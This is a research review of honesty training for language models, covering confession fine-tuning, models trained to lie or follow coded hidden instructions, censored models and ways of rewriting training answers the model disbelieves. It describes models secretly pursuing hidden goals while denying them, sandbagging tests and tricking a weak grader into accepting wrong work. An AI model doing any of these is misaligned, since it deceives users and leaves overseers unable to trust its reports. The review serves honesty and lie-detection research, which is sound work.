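In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan introduced self-report fine-tuning. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two short conversations from each. In one, the assistant gives the right answer, the user asks whether that was the truth, and the assistant says yes. In the other, the assistant gives the wrong answer and says no when asked the same question. For example, it calls the death of cells from injury or disease "apoptosis" (the right word is "necrosis") and then admits that this was untrue.

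In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on both of the assistant's replies in all 770 conversations. The first reply in each conversation is a wrong answer to a question the model can answer correctly, so half of the replies train the model to say something it disbelieves. The second reply is an admission that is true and that the model believes.

The tests were very different from the training. The model carried out a long task while secretly pursuing a second goal, which its instructions told it to keep confidential. In one task it tutored a user while trying to get the user's email address. In another it arranged travel for a group of visitors but booked only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a secret objective. They asked the same question after tasks with no hidden goal, to catch false confessions, and combined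 the results in a standard score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of confessions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden goals that the model confesses to. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before training, because it always denied having a secret objective, and 0.98 afterwards. Under open-ended questioning, it revealed 28–100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, compared with none before. It was less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour could cause harm, scoring 0.32 and 0.55 on two such questions, partly because some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. After training, it still pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before.

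The method had two drawbacks. On new questions like those in the training set, the model gave false answers 39% of the time, though when asked about its answers, it reported on them accurately 96% of the time. It also became less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, doing so in 61% of cases, down from 72%.

The loss of obedience complicates the main result because the order to keep the goal secret was a developer's instruction. A less obedient model would reveal more without being more honest. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the effect but was not the main cause. To avoid the side effects of training, they also tried leaving the working model unchanged and giving its transcripts to a fine-tuned copy, which they questioned instead. The copy still scored 0.90.

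### True admissions that the model disbelieves

Li and colleagues then asked whether the admissions have to match the truth or the model's beliefs. They took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and kept those that GPT-4.1 answered wrongly ten times out of ten, with the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They made two training sets that differed only in the admissions. If the question had been about the capital of Australia, and the model had believed it was Sydney, the sets would have looked like this:

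| First answer | Admission that matches the truth | Admission that matches the belief |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Yes, that was true | No, that was false |
| "Sydney" | No, that was false | Yes, that was true |
| Effect on confessing hidden goals | Mostly disappeared | Mostly returned |

This is probably the closest published experiment to the Canberra case. In one training set, every admission is true but the model disbelieves it, and in the other, every admission is false but the model believes it. Training on the false admissions it believed taught the model to confess its hidden goals, while training on the true ones it disbelieved mostly did not.

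Disobedience doesn't explain the difference, because the disobedience came from training the model to give wrong answers, and both sets contain the same first answers. It is less certain what the model believed, because the researchers measured belief only by repeated sampling. On a very hard exam question, a model that gives the same wrong answer seven times in ten may be repeating a guess rather than stating a belief.

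The experiment also can't show whether training on the disbelieved truths made the model less honest, because the untrained model already had an F1 score of 0, the lowest possible. A model that had learned to report the opposite of what it believed would deny the hidden goals it had and confess to ones it didn't have, so it would also score 0. False confessions after tasks with no hidden goal would rise in that case, but not if the model had learned nothing.

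In another test, the researchers reversed only a random 10% of the admissions in the original training set, and the model still confessed less. Ordinary training data may contradict a model's beliefs about as often, judging by the conflicts that Xue and colleagues counted. But the reversed admissions were false statements about easy questions, so the same share of correct answers that the model disbelieves might do less harm.

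### Errors the model made itself

The method depended on training the model to give wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, and presented a wrong answer as one the model had already given, most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared. The model revealed no details in any of the four tasks.

Their explanation is that GPT-4.1 had almost nothing to learn from the admissions, because it already reported on such answers with 99% accuracy. Training it only to give wrong answers, with no admissions, lowered that accuracy to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. In the full method, then, the wrong answers push the model towards misreporting and the admissions correct it. Correcting an existing fault probably changes the model more than training it on something it already does.

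Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried in 2026 to keep the honesty without the wrong answers. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. Then they trained two versions on the same questions. For one they supplied a wrong answer that the model had never given, and for the other they used a mistake it had really made, which is on-policy text. (*Spilling the Beans* uses "on-policy" for any error that the model learns to produce, including supplied ones.)

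| | Before training | Trained on supplied errors | Trained on its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions that GPT-4.1 can answer | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Confessions to wrong answers minus confessions to right ones, under orders to conceal mistakes | About 5 points | 48 points | 5 points |
| Rejects its own wrong answer when asked about it | (not measured) | 27% | 47% |
| Rejects a wrong answer it never gives | (not measured) | 89% | 89% |

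The model trained on its own errors stayed almost as reliable as the original but learned very little that carried over. It and the version trained on supplied errors both did well when they weren't told to hide anything. They differed when told to defend their answers and conceal any mistakes, most of all on the tutoring tasks with a hidden goal. On those tasks, the version trained on supplied errors confessed almost every time, and only it reliably stated the goal under open-ended questioning. Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result because they had hoped to improve the method. All the results come from one model, and mostly from a single training run.

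One possible reason is that the model believed its own mistakes, so admitting them was like making the disbelieved admissions in the exam experiment. To test this, the researchers made two training sets from the model's own errors. The model had given the wrong answers in one set with an average probability of 0.13, and those in the other with an average of 0.65. The two trained models confessed to hidden goals about equally often, and both did so far less often than the model trained on supplied errors. This is evidence against the explanation, but the test was small. The 0.65 figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment, which used questions the model got right at least 40% of the time, so it couldn't have given any one wrong answer more than 60% of the time. The researchers must have used other questions or calculated the probability differently.

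They suggest that a model carries over to new settings the habit of reporting what it believes. That agrees with the exam experiment but fits poorly with their finding that the strength of the belief made no difference. A simpler explanation is that training a model on its own occasional mistakes barely changes it, so there is no new dishonesty for the admissions to correct. The supplied errors may also have made the model less obedient, as they did in the original study, and the two versions differed only on tests that instructed the model to conceal something.

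Either way, training on the supplied errors made the model much more open about its hidden goals, even though those errors contradict its beliefs more sharply than its own errors do. This complicates the worry about Canberra, because it shows that a mismatch between a model's training text and its beliefs doesn't always teach it to hide what it knows.

The effect of training on disbelieved answers seems to depend heavily on what follows them. Training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers alone made it worse at reporting its errors, while training it on similar wrong answers, each followed by an admission, made it more willing to reveal secrets. The false answers in the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had no admissions after them, which may be one reason their models turned out so differently. But the model trained on supplied errors and admissions still gave wrong answers to nearly half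 of a set of new questions that it could have answered correctly. Although it admitted these errors afterwards, this looks a lot like a general habit of asserting things it disbelieves.

### Models with something to hide

The largest study of honesty training is *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), in which Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested many methods on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. The best single method was to fine-tune the models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a monthly research review, this raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a suitable prompt raised it to 65%. The average covers five settings unlike the training data. In three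 of them, the researchers had first trained the models to lie.

Models trained to lie are convenient for testing honesty training because researchers know what the models are hiding. But the honesty training can also destroy what they were hiding. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) rebuilt one type of model from earlier studies. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in a coded string, such as an order to answer in Polish, and to deny it. At first, the model obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed less than 1% of the time.

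After self-report fine-tuning, the model confessed 59% of the time but obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were false. After training on Anthropic's honesty data, it obeyed 13%, and it also confessed on 52% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Even training on 500 examples of ordinary chat from the Alpaca dataset cut obedience to 8%. Judging by the counts from one run, the model confessed in 21 of the 22 cases where it had still obeyed. That rate is less impressive because the model also confessed often when it had done nothing.

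Basani and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study did not report how often its models still followed their hidden instructions after honesty training. Some of the rise from 27% to 52% could therefore come from models that had stopped following the instructions and so had nothing to conceal. This problem would affect only the settings where the behaviour was trained in, and the effects of other kinds of training may last longer. In later discussion, Basani tested a model that had been trained on documents to believe that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. Training on ordinary chat data lowered its belief in the claim from 77% to 29%, which is a large drop but proportionally smaller than the one for the coded instructions.

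It is also uncertain what such models believed in the first place. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, points out that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence by reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them it reports only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In a reversal of the Canberra problem, the creators of those models checked what the models said and assumed what they believed.

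*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoided these problems by using models that commercial developers had already trained to withhold information. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 true facts that a good set of answers would mention.

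The researchers then fine-tuned the models on honesty data unrelated to China. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of the facts that appeared in its answers over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Even before this training, the models could judge the accuracy of their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model, as long as the researchers presented the answers as someone else's.

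These models are a natural example of knowledge surviving training that pushed against it. The labels were presumably false or evasive, so the example doesn't show that knowledge would survive training on correct answers in the same way.

Ordinary Alpaca data also made the Qwen models more truthful, though honesty data helped more. The blog post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) used the same 90 questions and found that official framing declined whether the training answers were true or false. Part of the gain from honesty training may therefore come from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty. But the Qwen model became less truthful when Casademunt and colleagues kept the Alpaca questions and replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek's model.

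### Was there any dishonesty to correct?

In *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI sometimes asked a model to write a report after its main answer during ordinary reinforcement learning. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any uncertainty. Another language model scores the report for accuracy. The researchers hope the model will treat the report as a separate channel in which honesty is always rewarded, even if its main answer was an attempt to fool the grader. Barak, Wu and colleagues have since defended this approach as a direction for safety research in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026).

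The researchers tested the method by putting the model in new situations where it sometimes behaves badly, for instance by deliberately doing poorly on a test, and counting how often its report mentioned the bad behaviour. The model already confessed fairly well before this training, and slightly better after it.

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran the study of 32 models, doubts that this improvement was an increase in honesty. Marks argues that honesty training carries over to new settings only if it includes examples where the model would otherwise have lied. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice doesn't make it more honest if it already says so. Marks's main evidence is that the version of self-report fine-tuning that trained only the admissions, where the model was already honest, had almost no effect elsewhere.

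By the same reasoning, confession training would improve honesty only if the model had been writing dishonest reports, and it probably hadn't. An analysis of the trained model's inaccurate reports found only confusion and ambiguity, not deliberate omissions. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, then checked the model from before the training and found none there either. Marks concluded that the trained model had probably become more thorough. An earlier suggestion was that it had learned what the scoring model rewarded, but this seemed less likely after Wu explained that the tests used a different judge with different instructions.

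Boaz Barak, another of the OpenAI researchers, acknowledged that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest reports and that the model already reported well without training. But he saw real gains from a small amount of training and was cautiously optimistic about the separate channel. The Anthropic group had tried several ways to build such a channel, and none worked better than making the model's normal answers more honest.

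Wu's strongest reply concerned an experiment in which a model had to write lines with a set number of words. The model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting the wrong length. As the grader became easier to fool, the model's reports became more honest, until it confessed to nearly all its failures. Wu argued that developers often create dishonesty by accident in this way, so the cases that Marks's condition requires may be common in ordinary training. Wu also thought that trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest.

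Much depends on how the accuracy of the reports would have changed without confession training, and nobody had run that comparison. Wu expected the reports to become much less accurate. Marks expected no decline and thought they might even improve, because in similar unpublished experiments models that learned to cheat did not start to hide it when asked. On the last point, about effort, Wu seems to be right that the extra effort is useful, and Marks seems to be right about when to call it honesty. A model that checks its work more carefully and reports more of its errors is more truthful, which helps its users, but it is more honest only if it knew about those errors before and left them out.

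### Correct answers that could teach honesty

Marks's condition implies that training a model on "Paris" should not make it more honest if it already believes, and says, that Paris is the capital of France. If the model gives that answer a probability of 99%, the gradient on the answer's logit is only −0.01, so the example hardly changes the model.

The label "Canberra" produces a large change in the model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, but there is still no dishonesty to correct. The Volvo B58 question is a better candidate for dishonesty, if the model really believed the correct answer that the probe favoured.

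Some results seem to contradict this, but it would be premature to conclude that the training taught honesty. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers, which the models must mostly have believed, the models' rate of deception fell slightly, and training on Alpaca data made the Qwen models more truthful. However, the questions that measure deception usually come with instructions that push the model to lie, and the Qwen models had learned their censorship in training. Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken the effect of such instructions or habits, as Basani found with coded strings.

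Developers who want correct answers to teach honesty need questions on which the model believes the correct answer but gives a different one. One way to find these questions is to compare the model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK.

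## Choosing and writing training answers

A training answer is often longer than the name of a city, and it can mix claims that the model believes, claims it has no view on and claims it thinks are false. Suppose a developer has this reference answer to the request "Tell me about Canberra":

"Canberra is an inland city in Australia. It is the national capital. Its lake filled up in 1964."

The model in the Australian example correctly believes that Canberra is an inland city, disbelieves the claim about the capital and has no settled answer about the lake. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards it for asserting all three claims. Researchers have proposed several ways to change training answers like these, mostly to reduce hallucinations rather than to keep a model honest. The table shows roughly what each would do in this example.

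| Approach | Resulting training answer | Consequence for the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All three claims | Rewards asserting a claim the model disbelieves |
| Delete what the model can't recall | "Canberra is an inland city in Australia." | Leaves the mistake alone |
| Keep everything and list the doubtful claims | All three claims, then a note that the capital and the lake are uncertain | Rewards asserting the claim and then doubting it |
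| Use the model's own answer | "Canberra is an inland city in Australia, a few hours' drive from Sydney, the capital." | Rewards the mistake |
| Use the model's own answer, checked against outside evidence | "Canberra is an inland city in Australia, a few hours' drive from Sydney." | Leaves the mistake alone |
| Relabel | "I don't know." | Rewards admitting ignorance, although the model thinks it knows |

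### Leaving out what the model does not know

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of deleting unfamiliar claims from training answers. They split long answers into single claims, used Llama 3.1 8B's word probabilities to estimate how uncertain it was about each, and deleted the most uncertain quarter. When asked about new people and subjects, models trained on the shortened answers made claims that were true more often than those of models trained on the full answers. But GPT-4o, judging helpfulness without regard to accuracy, rated their answers as less helpful.

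Their own method, UNIT, keeps the full answer and adds a note at the end that lists the uncertain claims. In most settings, the trained models identified the uncertain claims better than chance (50%), with a balanced accuracy of up to 72%. The note was nearly useless for identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy between 50% and 55%. Even the best possible cut-off for uncertainty would have reached only about 62%, because some uncertain claims are true and some confident ones are false.

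The note would also be wrong for the claim about the capital. The model gives that claim a low probability because it is confident in a different answer, so "I'm uncertain whether Canberra is the capital" would be another statement it doesn't believe.

Word probabilities also depend on how a claim is phrased. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore questioned the model instead. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

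1. GPT-5-mini splits the reference answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It rewrites the reference answer without the claims that fail the recall test. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

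A claim passes the recall test if

(questions with at least one supporting answer) ≥ 2, and (questions with at least one contradicting answer) ≤ 2.

The claim about the lake would fail because few answers would give the right year. The claim about the capital would probably fail too, unless several questions revealed the answer, such as "Canberra is the capital of which country?" The rule requires support from two questions to guard against questions like this.

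Becker and colleagues spent about $44 applying Recall Rewrite to 3,468 conversations that volunteers had written. It removed 8,199 claims, about a fifth of those that needed factual knowledge, and turned 302 answers into refusals. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the result. For comparison, they trained models on answers with the uncertain claims cut and on answers the base model had written itself, a method from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people.

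| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Uncertain claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The rise from 34.1 to 76.4 overstates the improvement, because the biography score counts every refusal as fully correct. The 252 refusals account for 50.4 of the 76.4 points. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people whom both the Recall Rewrite model and the ordinary one wrote about. For them, the share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, and the average biography had 4.4 fewer true claims and 7.6 fewer false ones.

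Most of the refusals were sensible, because the ordinary model had got less than 40% of its claims right for 224 of the 252 people. For example, it had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model also correctly refused more questions about made-up concepts (66% compared with 44%). But it refused some requests that need no facts, such as requests for jokes and poems. GPT-5-mini also wrote seven training refusals by mistake, when no claim had failed the test. One of these replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza.

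To test whether unknown claims cause the errors, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known factual claims in the training answers while holding the number of refusals fixed. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims the model made in biographies were true. The figure was 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Making half the claims unknown lowered accuracy about as much as making all of them unknown, although the answers in those two training sets were also somewhat shorter.

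The model contradicted many of the "unknown" claims in this experiment. For about four fifths of the removed claims, at least one of the model's ten answers was incompatible with the claim. Some of these answers must have been guesses, but others were firm. One reference answer correctly gave dark matter as about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's matter and energy combined. It also attributed the lyrics of the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to a U2 song all ten times.

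These look like disbelieved correct labels. Recall Rewrite deletes them, which avoids rewarding the model for contradicting itself, but the model still believes the figure is 27%. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the Recall Rewrite model scored 55.5% and the ordinary model 54.4%, so the method seems to have done little to correct or strengthen false beliefs. Entropy weighting has a similar effect without any rewriting.

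Counting how often the contradicting answers agree with one another would separate such false beliefs from guesses. This would be easy, since Becker and colleagues have published the model's answers.

### Training on the model's own text

FLAME avoids unfamiliar text by having the base model write the training answers to factual questions. A second stage trains the model to prefer more factual answers. Lin and colleagues report that the complete method made answers more factual without harming the model's ability to follow instructions.

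When Becker and colleagues tested the first stage alone, the share of true claims fell slightly, both in biographies and in a second test on a wider range of subjects. This suggests that a model's own text is a poor guide to which facts it has learned, since a base model also generates made-up claims. The result doesn't refute the complete method, because they left out its second stage.

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, got much better results by filtering the model's text. They compared two filters. One kept the claims that a reference document supported, and the other kept the claims that a truth probe scored as true. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, with the same number of claims in each version of a training answer. These are the results for Mistral 7B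 on biographies of new people:

| Source of the training text | Filter | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia | Truth probe | 66.9% |
| The model | Random choice of claims | 53.4% |
| The model | Reference documents | 69.5% |
| The model | Truth probe | 76.6% |

The model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of model and subject, though in one the lead was only 0.1 points. This is surprising because the probe let through more false claims than the reference documents did. Whether the model represented its training claims as true seems to have mattered more for accuracy on new subjects than whether they were true.

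There are at least two reasons for caution. The claims only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those only the documents supported, so the model may partly have learned to be vague, and vague claims are easier to get right. The probe was also trained on labels from the document check, so it may detect accuracy as much as belief. The gains also had a drawback, because the trained Mistral models made only about 10 to 13 claims per biography, down from 63, and refused more than a quarter of the requests.

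Training a model on its own text is honest, because it rewards the model for saying what it already believes, but it can also entrench false beliefs. The model in the Australian example would write that the capital is Sydney, and a probe that tracks its beliefs would not flag the sentence. Each such example changes the weights only slightly, but always in favour of Sydney. Neither Newman and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues measured whether the models' existing mistakes became more entrenched, and an average over hundreds of new subjects would hardly show it.

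### Rewarding "I don't know"

An older approach keeps the question and replaces the answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) defined an honest model as one that answers the questions it can and admits when it can't. They sampled several answers from Llama 2 chat models to each of 8,000 trivia questions. If the share of correct answers fell below a threshold, they replaced the training answer with an apology for not being able to answer. In one variant, they made each sampled answer its own training example and replaced the wrong ones with apologies, so a question with nine right answers and one wrong one produced nine correct answers and one apology.

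R-Tuning, another early method, also uses "I don't know" as the label for questions the model can't answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was correct. Both methods would treat the capital of Australia as a question the model can't answer. With the paper's sampling settings, which discard unlikely answers, the model would say "Sydney" all 256 times.

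Wei and colleagues then replaced fixed labels with a reward:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

This works like the reward with which Katie Kang and colleagues taught models to abstain, except that answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of 60%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the questions from the same collection as its training data, without any documents to consult:

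| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with −1 for "I don't know" | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL removed most of the wrong answers and lost few correct ones. R-Tuning removed fewer wrong answers and lost more correct ones, and it also made the model say "I don't know" more often in other subjects. On a set of school maths problems, the R-Tuning model said it didn't know 91% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. The TruthRL model scored 85% on the same problems. One likely reason is that TruthRL adjusts to what the model can answer as training goes on, while the R-Tuning labels are fixed at the start.

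### Why confident errors are different

"I don't know" is a suitable answer for the claim about the lake because the model doesn't know. For the capital, it is neither the correct answer nor what the model believes. A model that has learned to give this answer has usefully stopped repeating a mistake, but it hasn't learned where the capital is, and it claims not to know even though it doesn't represent itself as ignorant.

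It is also hard to teach a model to abstain on its confident errors, because its internal states for them resemble those for its correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided errors by whether they came from something the model had learned about the subject. An example of one that did is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned alongside him. To classify an error, they blocked the model's attention to the name in the question. If the answer's probabilities shifted more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated" with the subject. Otherwise, the model had made little use of the name.

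They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model refused:

- 82% of those with unassociated errors
- 28% of those with associated errors
- 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly

Its refusals therefore didn't pick out the associated errors at all. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%. Truth probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about well-known subjects and 1% of answers about obscure ones. "Sydney" is presumably an associated error.

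Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, sorted errors by confidence instead. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. When they measured confidence by output probability, about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on a trivia test were delusions. When they asked the model to state its confidence, over 60% were. After they trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong, the models still refused less often on questions that had produced delusions than on those that had produced other errors.

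Reinforcement learning has a further problem with an error that hardly ever varies. TruthRL samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces each one according to

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When a group contains only wrong cities, every answer scores −1, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If a group contains seven answers of "Sydney" and one "I don't know", training reinforces the "I don't know" as strongly as it would have reinforced a single "Canberra" in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between their rewards. Whether the model learns to correct this mistake or to abstain may therefore depend on which reply it produces first.

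Wei and colleagues report that high-confidence wrong answers became much less common after TruthRL training. But when the model answered without documents, its share of correct answers fell slightly, so on balance the training replaced mistakes with abstentions rather than correct answers.

### Making a correction last

If users need to know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, developers have to change the model's belief or supply the fact some other way. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

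Developers could teach the model a fact before training it to assert that fact. For example, if the model already believes that Canberra is Australia's capital when fine-tuning begins, training it to give that answer no longer rewards it for contradicting its beliefs. When Xue and colleagues taught facts in this order, most of the conflicts with the models' confident beliefs remained. Training on many synthetic documents might resolve more of them. No one seems to have compared the honesty of a model taught in this order with that of a model trained only on the answers.

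Another option is to put the evidence in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues gave models 20 relevant passages with each question, delusions fell by 65–72%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 69% to 88%. This shows that models often stop making a confident mistake when the prompt contains the correct answer, but the experiment involved no training.

Wei and colleagues trained models both with and without retrieved documents. Without documents, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raised Llama's error rate by 27 points, as the table above shows. With documents, it raised the rate by only 6 points, from 43.5% to 49.3%. TruthRL with documents cut the error rate to 19.4% and raised the share of correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The models also had the documents during the test, so these figures don't show how much of the benefit came from the training.

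In theory, including a passage that supports the correct answer in the prompt should make the model's trained answer more honest. If the passage states that Canberra is the capital and the model then gives that answer a 95% probability, the loss is only 0.05. Training rewards the model for reporting evidence it can see, and its weights barely change. Because they barely change, the model may well say "Sydney" again without the passage. This method suits systems that will always have documents to consult.

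Developers could also attribute the claim to a source. The reference answer might read, "According to the Australian government, the capital is Canberra." A model that believes the capital is Sydney could still accept that the government names Canberra, and if so, it could write the sentence honestly. This is only an inference, and attribution may not correct the model's belief, since models fine-tuned to speak as historical figures hardly changed their own beliefs. Attribution could even strengthen the habit of predicting what an authority would say. But the model might learn the claim and ignore the attribution, as models ignore warnings in negation neglect, and it would then hold a true belief.

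A fuller answer could explain why the claim is true, for example by saying that Australia's founders chose a new site for the capital as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and that parliament moved there in 1927. The support for fuller answers comes from the experiments with varied documents and immersive answers, which used false facts. There seems to be no test on true answers that a model disbelieves.

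Each reason in an explanation is another claim that the model may not know, which Becker and colleagues' results show is a drawback. A developer could run the recall test on the reasons and keep those that the model already accepts. For example, if the model knows that Parliament House is in Canberra, that fact supports the correction without adding anything unfamiliar. Because of negation neglect, the explanation should also avoid repeating the mistake it corrects.

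Whatever method they choose, developers should check whether the model believes the answer as well as whether it gives it. Before training, they could write questions that depend on the fact without asking for it, such as where to go to watch a parliamentary debate, and keep them out of the training data. Researchers have widely used such questions to test implanted false facts, but apparently not to check whether true corrections have worked. A truth probe can add to the evidence but shouldn't replace the questions.

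The check should include neighbouring facts that a correction could damage, such as Australia's largest city. Training on neighbouring facts can also damage the corrected one. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional creatures and found that each delusion had, on average, 27 similar training questions with the same answer. Removing the similar questions cut delusions from 0.7% of answers to 0.1%. A training set with dozens of questions about Australian cities, nearly all answered "Sydney", might therefore cause the mistake that a single example about the capital is supposed to fix.

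### Options by type of claim

| The model's view of the true claim | What to do | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it and says it | Keep the claim | None | Good for accuracy: Becker and colleagues varied the share of such claims directly, though in one small model |
| Seems to believe it but usually says something else, as with Volvo Buses | Keep the claim | Finding such cases takes a probe or repeated questioning | Inferred |
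| Has no settled answer, and users don't need the fact | Leave the claim out, or reward "I don't know" | Less detail and some needless refusals | Good for reducing false statements, mostly in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Has no settled answer, and users need the fact | Teach it from documents first, or use self-distillation to limit forgetting | More text or computation | Moderate: self-distillation protects old facts, but its effect on bluffing is untested |
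| Disbelieves it, and users don't need the correction | Leave the claim out, or reduce its weight in the loss | The mistake remains | Moderate for protecting other abilities, inferred for honesty |
| Disbelieves it, and users need the correction | Teach it first through varied text that explains it, then fine-tune, then test what follows from it | Possibly thousands of documents for each fact, with some mistakes surviving | Weak to moderate: one direct test with a modest effect, and stronger results for false facts |
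| Disbelieves it, but documents will always be available | Put the evidence in the prompt, in training and in use | Retrieval for every question | Good for accuracy, untested for honesty and for lasting belief |
| Disbelieves it, and neither documents nor further pretraining is practical | Attribute the claim to a source | The belief may not change | Untested |
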